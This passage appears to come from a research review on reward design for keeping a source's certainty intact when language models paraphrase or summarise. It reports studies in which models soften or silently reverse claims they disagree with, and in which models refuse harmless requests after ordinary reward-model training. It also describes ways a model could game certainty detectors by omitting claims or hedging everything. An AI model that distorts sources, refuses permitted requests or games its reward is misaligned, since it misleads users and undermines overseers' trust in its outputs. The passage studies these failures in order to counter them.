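Later work makes the reward more detailed. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards each claim's consistency with the supplied evidence. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a factuality reward with extra terms for detail and relevance, which keep the model from writing very short answers. But adding terms doesn't ensure that a model learns from each of them. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a calibration reward closely tracked the factual accuracy reward throughout training and gave little separate information about confidence. A content term that varies more than a certainty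 term could similarly mask it.

Vagueness can also be a way to avoid errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to caption images and discounts the reward for captions with too many phrases of the form "X or Y", which can hedge between two descriptions. The discount multiplies the reward by

exp(−c · max(0, n − n₀))

where n is the number of such phrases, n₀ is the number allowed without penalty and c sets the severity. A similar discount for paraphrases would have to count only the hedges that go beyond those in the source, or it would punish faithful outputs.

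Training can make a model too cautious even when no one intends it. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives two examples of a model trained with an ordinary reward model refusing harmless requests. A detector that is too cautious, like the rules Fu and colleagues used to grade evidence, would directly encourage this behavior.

### Training that weakens claims

Existing training can also push models to weaken what a source says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 940 pairs of documents written for the study. Each document reports the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair differ only in their main claim, which agrees with a typical model's beliefs in one and contradicts them in the other. The topics include health misinformation, social bias, false facts, mathematics and open questions on which models have no firm beliefs.

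The researchers had 22 model versions from eight families summarize the documents. A judge model counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Softening "confirmed" to "claims" counted as unfaithful, as did adding words like "falsely", correcting the claim, refusing, or reporting the opposite. The main measure is the difference in faithfulness rates between the two versions of the documents.

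Every model had a gap, from 3.8 points for an early version of Tulu 3 to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the open questions, the gap was always close to zero. Two families of open models have published versions from each stage of training, which show where the gap grew:

| Model | After training on example answers | After training on preference pairs | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
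| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The largest increases came with preference pairs, and the errors became harder to notice. For documents on safety-related topics, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that silently reversed a disputed claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. A certainty judge built for source-output pairs that make the same claim might not handle such reversals properly, because the output can sound as confident as the source.

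The changes were milder in summaries of real documents. Seven models summarized 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful. Most of these errors were hedges, and almost none were reversals. The posts had no matching versions that the models agreed with, so some of the hedging may occur because models tend to write "the author claims" about any informal post.

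These results don't necessarily conflict with Belem and colleagues' finding that certainty shifts in scientific rewriting were almost unrelated to a model's beliefs. Most of the scientific findings in their study were probably too specialized for the models to have firm beliefs about. A model could inflate routine findings and also weaken claims it considers false or harmful, so training only against inflation could make the weakening worse.

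An experiment by Zahraei and colleagues suggests that safety training causes only part of the gap on safety-related topics, though they attribute much of the gap to it. When they trained a model without safety data, the gap on those topics fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, leaving about four fifths of it. The gap on facts and mathematics rose from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

They also used Tulu 3's reward model to score pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses built from fixed templates. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on open questions, 78.6% on safety-related topics and only 23.1% on false facts. In a second test with real outputs, it showed no significant preference on safety-related topics, so it is unclear how strongly it favors faithfulness there.

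Zahraei and colleagues came closest to a remedy by using new preference pairs. They took the version of Tulu 3 8B that had learned only from example answers and trained it on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a document the model disagreed with. Its gap was then 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the version trained on the original pairs. But the starting model had a gap of only 6.3 points in the main test, which used a slightly different prompt. The new pairs may therefore have avoided most of the increase seen with the original pairs without improving on the starting model. The researchers didn't measure the effect on safety or general ability.

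In their prompting test, telling Gemma 3 12B to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment reduced its faithfulness on social topics by 26.3 points. Without the instruction, the model often reported the claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. A reward's penalty for deflation should therefore apply only to the report of the source's claim, so that the model can still disagree in a separate note.

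### Training for the source's certainty

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a model to preserve its source's level of certainty and then tested the result with new human ratings, so it is unknown whether the two-penalty reward would work.

The most closely related work trains models to express their own confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples several answers to estimate how confident a model is, adds a matching phrase such as "It is possible", and trains the model on the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same goal and measures success as 1 minus the average difference between expressed and internal confidence.

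Used unchanged for paraphrasing, this training could do harm, because a model that was sure about drug X would score better if it dropped "may". But replacing the model's internal confidence with the source's certainty gives

1 − average of |c(output claim) − c(source claim)|

which penalizes inflation and deflation equally. The original measure also adjusts for how often each level of confidence occurs, so a model that always sounds equally sure scores only 0.5. A certainty reward needs similar protection. If most of the training sources contain hedges, a model can score well by hedging everything, so the sources should include about as many confident claims as tentative ones.

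The reward also has to penalize omission. If the detector compares only claims that appear in both texts, a model can avoid any certainty penalty on the fracture claim by leaving it out. Omitting a claim should therefore lower the content term q by more than the penalty the model could avoid. Summaries have to omit something, so for them q should depend mainly on the most important claims.

Using several detectors makes it harder to exploit the errors of any one of them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives a formula for combining rewards r cautiously:

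combined reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

A smaller β gives more weight to the worst score. If two detectors give rewards of 0 and −0.4 and β is 0.1, the combined reward is −0.33, while the plain average would be −0.2. The extra weight helps only when the detectors disagree. If both miss the same exaggeration, the output still gets the full reward.

The final evaluation needs a detector that was not used in training, preferably one of a different kind. Roit and colleagues used an entailment model to supply the reward, and anyone who judged their summaries by that model alone would have thought the problem was almost solved.

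People also need to label new outputs during training, because a detector's error rates can change as the model's writing changes. The sample should include many of the outputs with the highest rewards, since outputs that exploit the detector's errors will be concentrated there. Untrained readers agree so little about how certain a statement sounds that each source-output pair needs about ten ratings, or 2,000 ratings for a sample of 200 pairs. If the detector's scores keep rising but the human ratings don't, the developer should pause training and correct the detector.
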